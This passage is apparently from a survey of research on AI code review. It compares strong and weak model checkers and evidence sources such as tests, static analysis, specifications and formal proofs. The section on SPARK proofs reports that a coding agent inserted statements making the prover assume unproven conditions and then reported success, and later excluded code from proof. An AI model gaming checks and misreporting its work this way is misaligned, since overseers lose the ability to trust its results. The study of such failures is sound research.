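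The fall in the share of reverted patches reflects the team's whole pipeline, so it is poor evidence of the reviewer's contribution. Engineers can also deal with a fault without a revert, by switching off the feature or repairing it with a new patch. Anthropic released new models during this period, so the writer may have made fewer mistakes. A smaller share of reverts also doesn't mean fewer of them. If merged patches exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverted patches rose by 20%. To isolate the reviewer's contribution, the team would have to replace it with a weaker one on a random sample of patches and compare the results.

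### Whether a model can find its own mistakes

Using the writer as its own checker makes sense only if a model can recognise mistakes it has just made. There is some evidence that it can. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that a separate grader raised Claude's success at producing structured files by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. The grader compared each file with a written list of requirements, which a checker of ordinary patches often lacks.

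*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested self-review on security flaws. The authors' company, Cobalt AI, makes the tool that found the flaws. The tool uses Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, so each proven flaw comes with an input that triggers it. A typical example is a C function that reserves memory for n integers of 4 bytes each. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the function needs 2³² + 4 bytes, but a 32-bit number goes back to zero at 2³², so the function reserves only 4 bytes, enough for one integer, and the program then tries to store more than a billion.

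The researchers returned 89 programs with proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19, and GPT-4o 12 of 18. Telling the models to write secure code in the first place had lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The models evidently knew about many of the flaws they had failed to avoid, so a mistake in writing code doesn't always come from a gap in knowledge.

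However, every program in the self-review test was vulnerable, so the test couldn't measure how often the models would have called safe code vulnerable. The models were also much weaker than the best models of 2026. Each reviewed only its own code, so the result doesn't show whether a weaker checker would have recognised fewer flaws.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers on the same code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and each then reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and had to return either the draft or a corrected version as the final program. Hidden tests determined whether programs were correct.

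| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Correct at the end | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | | | 71.6% | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% | $0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | none | | | 91.4% | $0.23 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | $0.39 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% | $0.38 |

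GPT-5.5, though not a small model, was clearly the weaker writer on these problems. When it reviewed Opus 4.7's drafts, it made the results worse, as supporters of strong checkers would predict. However, it fixed as many of Opus 4.7's wrong drafts as Opus 4.7 itself did, though with only ten wrong drafts this comparison is very rough. The harm came from changes it made to programs that already worked. A checker that could only flag problems would do less damage, because the writer could reject a bad suggestion.

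Self-review helped GPT-5.5 a lot and Opus 4.7 not at all. The cheapest way to reach 91.4% was to have Opus 4.7 write the program without review, at about half the cost of having it repair GPT-5.5's drafts. So a company with a limited budget may get more from a stronger writer than from a stronger checker, at least for short, self-contained programs.

### What benchmarks show about size

Early benchmarks mostly favoured large models. *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024) asked models to judge solutions to programming problems and found that larger versions of Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 judged much better than smaller ones. Problems that were easier to solve were not always easier to judge, which suggests that judging and writing code are partly different skills. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested models from about 1 billion parameters up to GPT-4-turbo.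 The small models struggled, and even GPT-4-turbo, which did best, often misjudged whether code was correct.

Smaller models that reason at length before answering can judge code better than larger models that don't. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks, with one correct answer in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen3 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 72% with 32 billion. Both versions beat Self-Taught, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained specifically to judge answers, which doesn't reason at length and scored 56%. Large commercial models still scored highest, led by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 82%, although Claude 4 Sonnet (80%) beat the larger Claude 4 Opus (76%).

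The poor result for Self-Taught is not strong evidence against specialised checkers like SWE-check, because training sets for judges often reflect people's general preferences and contain little code. Choosing the better of two answers is easier than a checker's usual job of judging one program on its own. When Jiang and colleagues had ten of the models score each program separately, most gave both programs in a pair the same score about half the time.

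A larger test, in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), comes much closer to ordinary review. It used 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the changes were merged, and people discovered the other half afterwards. Each model received the repository and the author's description of the change, without being told that there was a bug, and ranked the problems it found by severity. Three other models decided whether any of these problems matched the known bug. The table averages the results for the two halves.

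| Checker | Known bug ranked first | Known bug in top five | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 58% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 57% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37% | 56% | $0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 55% | $1.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 44% | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 33% | $0.24 |

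Opus 5 was well ahead, so strength helped. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, nearly matched Sol, the larger model in its family, at about a third of the cost. Luna also beat Opus 4.6, a leading model from five months earlier, so a recent small model can be a better checker than an older large one.

Part of Opus 5's lead came from reporting more problems, about six per review compared with about three for Sol and Luna. When Yang and colleagues asked for more comprehensive reviews, Sol's score rose from 57% to 63% at slightly lower cost, while Opus 5's hardly changed. This reduced the gap between them from about 15 points to 8 or 9. The researchers' test, CRBugBench, doesn't count false alarms, so some of Opus 5's extra findings may have been wrong.

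The way the models failed supports the claim that review requires understanding. The six large models opened the file containing the bug in 96% of reviews and reported a problem in that file in 80%, but identified the actual bug in only 56%. When they missed the bug, they had usually opened the right file but misunderstood the code.

Yang's team also varied the amount of thinking, though only for Luna. Luna's score rose from about 36% at its lowest setting to 57% at its highest, while the cost per review rose 23-fold. Reducing a checker's thinking can therefore save a lot of money, but it can also make the checker miss more than a third of the bugs it would have caught. The best test of the case for strong checkers would compare Opus 5 thinking briefly with Luna thinking at length for the same price, but neither Yang's team nor OpenAI's ran it.

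On another 800 tasks from two very large company repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of these bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, so the checker more often had to understand the surrounding program. Yang and colleagues ran only four of their strongest models on these tasks. If small models fall further on such code, the public results understate the case for a strong checker.

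### Tests that a small model won

Some benchmarks contradict this ranking. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes. Haiku found 29% of the bugs and Sonnet 25%, and Haiku cost less than a third as much per review. On a separate benchmark of 50 real patches, Haiku scored 41% and Sonnet 22%. Haiku 4.5 was also among the best models in *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tested review over several rounds of discussion and revision.

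Haiku's advantage came partly from being less cautious. It reported 38% more problems than Sonnet in the main test, but 49% of them were real, compared with 56% of Sonnet's. Sonnet also did better when Kumar and colleagues gave serious bugs more weight. The result shows that a stronger model can be a worse reviewer if it doesn't report problems it is unsure about. A different prompt might correct this.

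Kumar tested models with a single prompt about the patch. Such tests probably understate the value of a strong checker, because a stronger model can make more use of its abilities when it can investigate. In CRBugBench, where models could search the repository with no set limit, Haiku 4.5 came last, though unlike most of the others it ran without extended reasoning. No model in Kumar's study did well on the 50 real fixes, where the best F1 was 0.066. The researchers had inferred the locations of these bugs automatically from the fixes, so faulty labels may explain some of the low scores.

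Entelligence AI, which sells a code reviewer and a service that assigns work to cheaper or more expensive models, provides tentative evidence on the newest models. Its *GPT-5.6 Luna vs GPT-6 Astra* reports that Luna found 69 real bugs in 50 patches, while Astra found 92 at 28 times the cost. About a quarter of Luna's findings were wrong, compared with 4% of Astra's. The difference was greatest for security bugs, where Luna found 9 of 24 and Astra found 19. However, GPT-5.6 Sol found 108 bugs in the same patches, more than Astra, which is newer and more expensive. Astra was one of the two judges that decided which bugs were real.

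### The price of strength, and who checks the strongest model

The extra cost of a strong checker may be easy to justify. In CRBugBench, Opus 5 cost $2.35 more per review than Luna and caught about 16 more bugs per 100 patches, so each additional bug cost about $15. Every patch in the test had a known bug. If only one in ten did, each additional bug would cost nearer $150, which is still modest compared with the cost of an engineer's time tracing a fault after release. At 30,000 patches a day, though, the strong checker would cost about $70,000 more. A company could reduce this by using the strong checker only on code where mistakes would do serious harm, such as code that controls who may sign in.

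A checker that shares the writer's training may share its blind spots. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated patches as more correct and less risky when the patches appeared to be their own work. In paddo's rough logs, models from other companies often found serious bugs in changes that Claude had passed. But using another company's model is not enough by itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that a lightweight outside reviewer did no better than the writer's own model in a fresh session.

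Some mistakes fool both strong and weak checkers. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, the author's description and a comment in the code both stated what a faulty condition was supposed to do. Every model approved the condition because it accepted that statement without checking that the code did it. A writer that describes its own work confidently could mislead its checker in the same way.

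The checker for the strongest available model must be a copy of it, a rival of similar strength or a weaker model. When Opus 4.7 reviewed its own drafts for the contest problems, it corrected only three of the ten wrong ones and broke three correct ones. Trębacz and colleagues expect OpenAI's writer and reviewer to improve together. They watch for signs that the reviewer is losing its advantage but acknowledge that they can't measure this directly.

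The best score on CRBugBench rose from 48% with Opus 4.6 to 72% with Opus 5 between February and July 2026, but this doesn't show that checkers are keeping up with newer writers. The benchmark uses a fixed set of bugs from changes dating back to 2015, many of them made before coding agents existed. If the checker is no stronger than the writer, it needs some other advantage, such as a fresh context, more time, or the results of running the code.

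## The case that evidence matters more than the checker's size

The third group of researchers thinks checkers fail mainly because the material they are given doesn't show whether the patch works, so a larger model given the same material will often be guessing too. These researchers would spend money on tests, static analysis and specifications before paying for a stronger checker.

### Checking the answer instead of trusting the program

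Computer scientists developed this approach, called program checking, long before language models could write code. It verifies each answer a program gives without examining the program itself. For instance, multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, takes a lot of arithmetic, but a checker can test a claimed product C with much less. It picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds.

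Checks that take little computation can be incomplete. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) gives the example of checking a complicated sorting program's output by confirming that the list is in order and has the right length. A list containing the wrong items could pass both tests, so the checker should also compare a fingerprint of all the items before and after sorting.

A certifying algorithm goes further and returns a certificate with each answer. If a program reports that two colours are not enough for a map, it can supply a ring of an odd number of countries, each bordering the next, and anyone can confirm that two colours are not enough for the ring. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes how the developers of the software library LEDA rewrote all its algorithms this way from about 1995. The checkers were so simple that the developers considered them evidently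 correct. Proof-carrying code applies the same idea to whole programs, with a formal proof as the certificate.

In each case, a simple checker can oversee a complicated producer because it has decisive evidence to check. A coding agent's patch usually comes with only a confident summary and perhaps some tests the agent wrote. Guo and colleagues therefore look for evidence at the time of review. They call a disputed requirement "groundable" if an independent check, such as a test or a sound static analysis, can determine whether the patch meets it.

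### Six checkers and three kinds of evidence

Guo's team kept each checker fixed and varied what it read. The main set of 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 came from ten open-source Python projects. Its 101 defective attempts consisted of the 76 omissions, 9 that broke something that had worked before, and 16 that changed no code. The team used 32 attempts at Django issues to settle the details of its method, then tested it without further changes on the other 122, of which 90 were defective.

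The six checkers, all from 2025 or earlier, were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, two versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3 with 235 billion, and GPT-4.1. Each voted five times on every patch, the majority decided, and a tie counted as an abstention.

The checkers accepted almost everything when given only the issue and the patch. Llama accepted all nine omissions among the Django attempts, and GPT-4.1's catch rate was 27%. Giving the checkers the full record of the agent's work did not help much, because they still had to work out for themselves which behaviour was missing. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 17% of omissions with the full record.

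The researchers then had a program organise the material. It matched the changed code to the requirements, listed possible gaps and added warnings about anything that looked risky, but nothing verified these notes. GPT-4.1's catch rate on the Django attempts rose to 0.91, but its false alarm rate also rose, to 0.86. The notes for one correct patch, to a PHP formatting tool, show why. They included warnings that the patch changed a test file and contained words from the issue, such as "array" and "echo", which is true of many good patches. On a separate set of 61 correct patches, three of the checkers accepted only 12, 5 and 7 when given such notes.

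The `isnull` patch from Django, whose guard still accepts the integer 1, went through all these conditions. Llama unanimously accepted it when shown only the patch. With the notes, Llama unanimously rejected it, and these notes, unusually, contained the right clue, a warning that the comparison could behave surprisingly for 0 and 1. But Llama also rejected about three quarters of correct patches when given notes of this kind, so its rejection was weak evidence that the patch was wrong. With the result of the official test, which the patch failed, Llama again rejected it unanimously, this time for a reason that didn't apply to correct patches.

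GPT-5.4's own test for this patch covered the missed case by setting the option to 1 and checking for an error, which the faulty guard never raises. The agent couldn't run the test because of problems with its environment, and it finished anyway. A harness that ran the patch's tests in a working environment should have caught this defect without any checker.

Weak checkers can recognise an omission once they are told what is missing. On 15 patches from which Guo and colleagues had deleted a necessary branch, Llama caught 7% of the defects with the organised notes alone, and GPT-4.1 caught 53%. With the missing piece also named in the notes, both models caught every defect. The difficulty is finding the missing piece. When the researchers asked a model to suggest what might be missing and did not check its suggestions, the false alarms returned.

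### What the official test results show

On the 122 held-out attempts, Guo and colleagues compared the unchecked notes with the results of the projects' official tests.

| Checker | Catch rate, notes | False alarm rate, notes | Catch rate, test results | False alarm rate, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
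| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 classified every attempt correctly, and the smallest model came close. Three of the checkers also reviewed 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each caught all 44 defective ones. Going from five votes to eleven changed accuracy by only one to three points on average, much less than better evidence did.

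Guo and colleagues stress that these results are an upper bound, because a company reviewing a new patch has no official tests for the behaviour it has just requested. The researchers also used the same official tests to decide which patches counted as defective, so the checkers had been given the answer. A few lines of ordinary code that rejected any patch that failed the tests would have scored 100%.

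Some of the models nevertheless misread the evidence. When the correct PHP patch passed both sets of official tests, all five of Llama's votes rejected it, and most stated that the tests had failed while quoting a line that showed they had passed. The issue described at length how the program had failed before the patch, which seems to have caused the error. The 72-billion Qwen model made this kind of mistake far more often. It contradicted the evidence it quoted in 173 of the 198 mistaken rejections examined, and clearer instructions didn't fix the problem. Guo and colleagues conclude that the harness should act on a decisive test result itself instead of having a small model interpret it.

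The table is weaker evidence about size than it appears. A checker that rejected patches at random would have equal catch and false alarm rates, and with the notes all six checkers were close to that. GPT-OSS-120B had the widest gap, at ten points, but the set had only 32 correct patches, so each one moves the false alarm rate by three points. The table therefore covers only a condition where no checker could tell good patches from bad and one where the evidence made the answer obvious. Size would matter most in between, where the evidence helps but the checker still has to work something out. Yang and colleagues tested that situation by letting models search a repository, and Claude Opus 5 clearly beat the smaller models.

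### A cascade without the official tests

Guo and colleagues also built a cascade that a company could use. It runs a series of checks and stops as soon as one produces a decision.

1. If the submission changes no code, reject it.
2. Run a static analysis, and reject the patch if it has introduced an error. Errors that were already in the program don't count. Without this exception the analysis would have rejected two correct Django patches.
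3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the issue and the patch, in up to three attempts. Run the test on the unpatched program, where it should fail because the requested behaviour is missing, and discard it if it doesn't. Then run it on the patched program. Accept the patch if the test passes and reject it if the test fails.
4. If nothing has settled the matter, give the issue, the patch and the results so far to Llama 3.1 8B, which votes five times and may abstain.

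The third step worked well on an issue about the permissions Django gives to uploaded files. Gemini's test saved a file and checked its permission code. The test failed on the unpatched program, where the permission code was 600 instead of the expected 644, so it was usable. It passed with the patch, and the cascade correctly accepted the patch without using Llama.

That was not typical. On 121 held-out attempts (the researchers couldn't score one of the 122), the cascade decided 89% of cases, with a catch rate of 0.76 and a false alarm rate of 0.66. On the Gemini attempts, the rates were 0.80 and 0.67. The published rates for the held-out set imply the following counts.

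| | Rejected | Accepted | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 68 | 15 | 6 | 89 |
| Correct | 21 | 4 | 7 | 32 |

Of the 19 patches the cascade accepted, 15 (79%) were defective, slightly worse than the 74% defect rate before review. The cascade was wrong in a third of its decisions, while rejecting every patch would have been wrong in 26%. Guo and colleagues describe the cascade as a stress test, and it clearly shouldn't be used as a reviewer as it stands.

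Llama, the last step in the cascade, caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. The first three steps decided only 36 attempts, about 15 of which were submissions that changed nothing, and the other 85 went to Llama. The results therefore mostly show how a small model performs without decisive evidence, which is the situation the cascade was meant to avoid.

The researchers had expected three changes to produce more usable tests. They reran 18 failed tests in more faithful copies of the projects' environments, but this led to no further decisions. They gave Gemini more help with running and repairing its tests, which raised the number of Django attempts decided by a test from 13 to 16 out of 32. They also suspected that Gemini might write tests that favoured the patch because it had seen it. They found no sign of this, and tests written without the patch were worse. The main problem was that some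 tests were too strict and others too lenient.

It isn't clear that a stronger checker would have solved this. GPT-4.1 reviewed 60 of the attempts with tools for searching and running code. When it reached a decision, it was wrong less often than the cascade: 36% of the time against 46% on the GPT-5.4 attempts, and 11% against 33% on the Gemini ones. But it reached a decision on only 31 of the 60, and used 58 to 84 times as many input tokens as the cascade. It also ran fewer than one command per patch on average, so it hardly used the chance to gather evidence.

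### Why a failed test counts for more than a passed one

One wrong output can show that a patch breaks a requirement, but a right output leaves every other input untested. In the cascade, 82% of patches that failed their generated test were defective, but only 30% of those that passed were correct. Guo and colleagues therefore advise against the cascade's rule of accepting a patch that passes its one generated test.

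One failure came from a Django issue with several parts. Gemini's test failed on the unpatched program and passed on the patched one, as it should. But the test covered only part of the required behaviour, and the official tests rejected the patch.

A failed test can also mislead, because the test itself may be wrong. For another Django issue, Gemini's test checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for. It failed on both the agent's patch and the fix written by Django's own developers. A failure therefore justifies rejecting a patch only if the patch caused it and the specification requires the behaviour being tested. The trial run on the unpatched program can't guarantee the second condition, because a test that is too strict will fail there too.

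The test results, at 0.82 for rejections and 0.30 for acceptances, were not much better than chance. Since 74% of the patches were defective, a patch rejected at random would have been defective 74% of the time, and one accepted at random would have been correct 26% of the time. Both figures are also rough, because the totals suggest they represent only 9 of 11 rejections and 3 of 10 acceptances.

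Researchers who study automatic program repair also treat a failed test as stronger evidence than a passed one. *Decided or Open?* (2026) marks a patch wrong if it fails a valid test twice in the same way, and leaves it "unknown" if it passes. A test is valid only if the developers' fixed version passes it twice and the buggy version fails it twice. A failure on an automatically generated test doesn't count if it comes from the environment, the wording of an error message, or output that the specification leaves open, such as the order of an unordered collection. Most of these safeguards depend on a known correct version of the program, which the checker of a new patch doesn't have.

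Some alarms are false even when there is a correct version to compare against. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an experiment in which generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Ten of those patches were in fact incorrect and the other six were false alarms, but somebody had to investigate all 16 to tell them apart.

### Tests written by newer models

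Gemini 2.5 Pro is old by late-2026 standards, and better models might write better tests. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 619 programming tasks in ten languages and 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for them. They had each model write tests for every task, then ran the tests on the patches. The official tests again determined which patches were correct.

| Model that wrote the tests | Defective patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
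|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3 30B, without training in test writing | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen3 30B, after that training | 72% | 52% |

Sol's tests caught the most defects but accepted only half of the correct patches. If 10 out of 100 patches were defective, the tests would reject about 9 of those and as many as 45 of the 90 correct ones, so only about one rejection in six would be right. The actual number of false rejections would be somewhat lower, because Lu and colleagues count a correct patch as not accepted when a test run gives no usable result. They also removed tasks that were easy for most models, so tests for ordinary work should do better. Still, failing a test written by a frontier model is often poor grounds for rejecting a patch automatically.

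A task involving the web server Caddy shows how one test can err in both directions. The issue reported that the server wouldn't start when someone listed several default addresses. Sol's test failed on the broken program and passed on the official fix, so it looked sound. But it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error message when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty list, so Sol and the agents that wrote the patches had to guess what the developers wanted.

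The results for Qwen3 are encouraging for supporters of small checkers. Qwen3 was trained further on records of a larger model writing tests, selected by how well those tests separated good patches from bad. Afterwards, its tests accepted about as many correct patches as Sol's, but also more than twice as many defective ones. The strongest models still wrote the best tests overall, so producing the evidence takes some of the ability that supporters of strong checkers want in the reviewer. In the cascade, too, the model that wrote the tests was much stronger than the one that voted.

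Property tests, which Osmani recommends, depend less on a model's guesses about where a bug might be. A person or an agent still has to state a rule, such as that decoding an encoded message must return the original, but a library then checks it against thousands of generated inputs.

### The specification as the gate

Zietsman (2026) argues that a company should write a specification first, because without one a checker can only compare the code with itself and with what it happens to know about the subject. Zietsman proposes that people describe the required behaviour as scenarios that a computer can run. A patch must pass these scenarios before anyone considers it, and AI checkers look only for problems the scenarios can't express, such as code that drifts from an unwritten design.

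Zietsman tested the argument with small functions that each contained one planted bug. Claude found five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error, in every run. It did worse on functions that broke the conventions of a particular trade. In a first trial, comments in the code stated those conventions, which gave the checker a specification. After Zietsman replaced them with neutral comments, Claude never noticed that one function estimated interest rates with the wrong kind of interpolation. The code was tidy and its arithmetic was sound, so its only error was breaking a bond market convention.

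The result was worse for a function on aircraft fuel reserves, where a bug swapped the required 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said in all five runs that the swapped values were the official rule. Another function accepted the external cause of an injury as a patient's main diagnosis, which medical coding rules forbid. Four models reviewed it five times each, and none noticed the error.

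The runnable scenarios caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were, as the paper acknowledges. A real team's scenarios would miss cases. The experiments still show that a strong model can do no better than a weak one when the code's correctness depends on a convention it has no information about. A company's internal rules are often of this kind, since they aren't in any model's training data.

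A specification can also help even if it can't be run. In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) had one model write short Python functions and another review them, after which the first could make corrections. On a benchmark with detailed descriptions and worked examples, review raised the share of correct programs by 9.8 points, from 78.0% to 87.8%. On a benchmark that typically gave one line of description and one example, review raised it by 2.3 points, from 67.5% to 69.8%.

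Miller attributes the difference to the richer specifications, which is plausible, although the two benchmarks also contain different problems. The reviewer had 32 billion parameters and the writer 14 billion, so the study doesn't test weak checkers. Miller also had the reviewer expand the brief descriptions with its own examples and edge cases before it looked at the code, but the result on the second benchmark stayed at 69.8%. The reviewer could add detail, but it had no information about which details the person who set the problem had in mind.

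### Giving a checker the findings of a rule-based tool

Experts can also write their knowledge as rules for a simple program to apply. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, did this at IBM for COBOL, an old programming language that many large organisations still depend on. They studied which errors their AI checkers kept missing and built an analyser that searches for more than 30 of them, such as writing to a file without confirming that it is open. They then added the analyser's findings to the checker's prompt as hints.

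The test ran four checkers, including Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B, on 100 COBOL programs with deliberate errors. Alone, the checkers found about 45% to 63% of the errors, and with hints they found 48% to 74%, depending on the model and the prompt. The errors they missed were often omissions, which fits Guo's results. Fandina and colleagues observe that models are good at recognising what is in a program but have trouble noticing what is missing.

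But when given hints, the checkers reported only 45% to 70% of the problems they had found without help, apparently because the hints drew their attention elsewhere. Similarly, four of the six checkers Guo's team tested did better with test results alone than with both test results and unchecked warnings.

IBM's way of counting errors suggests a simpler arrangement, which is to run the analyser and the unaided checker separately and combine their lists. Nobody knew how many errors the programs contained, so the researchers took the total to be everything that either one had found. By that measure, the combined list would score 100%. Hints can still be worthwhile because the checker explains problems that the analyser only flags, but a company that wants to catch the most defects should keep the analyser's own list as well. The study didn't measure false alarms.

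### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Formal proof is the strongest evidence available for a program because it covers every input instead of a sample. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how coding agents at the German security company secunet wrote cryptographic and networking software in SPARK, a language designed for proof. A tool called GNATprove checked 49,280 conditions. Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality. In Philipp's view, the constant factor was the prover, not the model. This is one engineer's impression of two strong models, so it is little evidence about weak ones.

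The software still contained defects. The agent's program for SSH, a standard way of connecting securely to another computer, combined the ingredients of its encryption keys in the wrong order. Every proof succeeded because nobody had stated the correct order as a condition to prove. For most of the software, including this program, the proofs established only that it wouldn't crash or misuse memory. When Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening exchange succeeded because it didn't depend on the order, but the first encrypted message failed.

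The agent sometimes evaded the prover as well. In an early version of one program, it couldn't prove certain conditions, so it inserted statements that made the prover assume they were true, then reported success. After a person noticed and Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded whole sections of code from proof instead. Philipp couldn't ban that automatically because some sections, such as those that handle network connections, are legitimately excluded.

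Specifications that people write carefully are often wrong too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a formal specification written by a person in the proof language Lean. They concluded that 80 of the specifications were flawed, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. In 15 cases, the specification was written as "the input is valid and the output is right" instead of "if the input is valid, the output is right". No program can satisfy the first version when the input is invalid, so this flaw can block correct code. Other specifications left out a requirement, which could let wrong code through.

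The researchers asked three agents to write programs and prove that they met these specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 104 problems, GPT-5.4 on 105 and Kimi K2.5 on 77, but 34, 33 and 24 of those problems, respectively, had a flawed reference. So nearly a third of the certified programs had a valid proof of a faulty statement. Such a program may still do what the English description asks, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

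The agents found most of the flaws by writing their own formal specifications from the English description and trying to prove them equivalent to the official ones. When a proof failed, the agent examined the difference. Between them, GPT-5.4 and Kimi blamed the official specification in 77 of the 81 problems where it, or a definition it relied on, was faulty, and in 8 of the 80 where it was sound. Comparing two independently written specifications could therefore be a useful job for a checker, even before anyone writes the code. In 13 other problems, however, the two specifications differed because the English allowed both readings. A checker can point out such a difference, but the person who asked for the program has to decide which behaviour they want.

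## Whether stronger writers make mistakes that weaker checkers miss

When neither a test nor a specification settles whether a patch works, the checker has to find faults by reading the code, and some faults are much easier to see than others. A company that measures its checker's catch rate and then switches to a stronger writer might find that the old rate no longer holds. Supporters of strong checkers expect this to happen regularly, making a fixed checker less useful as writers improve. The best-controlled evidence for their claim comes from mathematics, while the evidence from code is more recent and less direct.

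### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer problems and then judge one another's answers. One was GPT-4o, and the other 14 were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems covered mathematics (2,347), general knowledge (1,196) and reasoning (901). The researchers did not test code. Every problem had a known answer, which they used for scoring but withheld from the checkers. Each checker received the problem and the writer's worked solution, wrote out its reasoning, and labelled the solution correct or incorrect.

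Strong writers fail mostly on hard problems, which could distort a comparison with weak writers, so Zhou and colleagues compared catch rates only on problems that every writer had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, which is much better at mathematics. Most checkers accepted the great majority of correct answers from every writer, and slightly more from strong writers.

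These two figures may overstate the effect of the writer's strength. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may be prone to some of the same errors. The grading may also have marked some of the strong writer's right answers wrong, and such mistakes distort the catch rate more when the writer seldom fails. But catch rates fell with stronger writers in all three subjects and for nearly all the checkers, including those from other developers. They also fell with a 235-billion-parameter checker, with two checkers that reasoned at length, and with a prompt to solve the problem first.

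*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on very difficult mathematics with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three models found errors more easily in the answers of Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. Sonnet 4 marked almost everything as correct and couldn't identify the errors in the other two models' answers. The two papers share some authors, so their findings aren't fully independent.

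### A wrong assumption in a tidy argument

Zhou's team suspected that weak writers' mistakes are easy to spot. They had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: a contradiction, a basic arithmetic or factual mistake, and a missing final answer. Wrong answers from stronger writers were less likely to contain any of these errors.

In one of their problems, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Both could pick odd primes (25 of the 36 combinations) or both could pick 2 (one combination), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, then counted the odd sums as even and concluded that the sum was always even. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction and gave the right answer. GPT-4o stated that both numbers had to be odd, overlooking the pair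 of 2s, and made no other mistake in reaching 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated the false statement in its own explanation, although its review of Llama's answer shows that it could solve the problem.

A patch can go wrong in the same way. The guard for Django's `isnull` option rests on one mistaken assumption, and the rest of the patch is consistent with that assumption. But a checker can run code, which it can't do with a written proof, and a persuasive explanation doesn't change the output.

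### When a stronger checker helps

Zhou and colleagues found that models that could solve more of the problems themselves were generally better checkers. The researchers scored each checker by averaging the share of wrong answers it caught with the share of correct answers it accepted, so random guessing would score 0.5. However, the benefit of a stronger checker depended on how hard the problems were, which the researchers measured by the share of all the models' attempts that succeeded.

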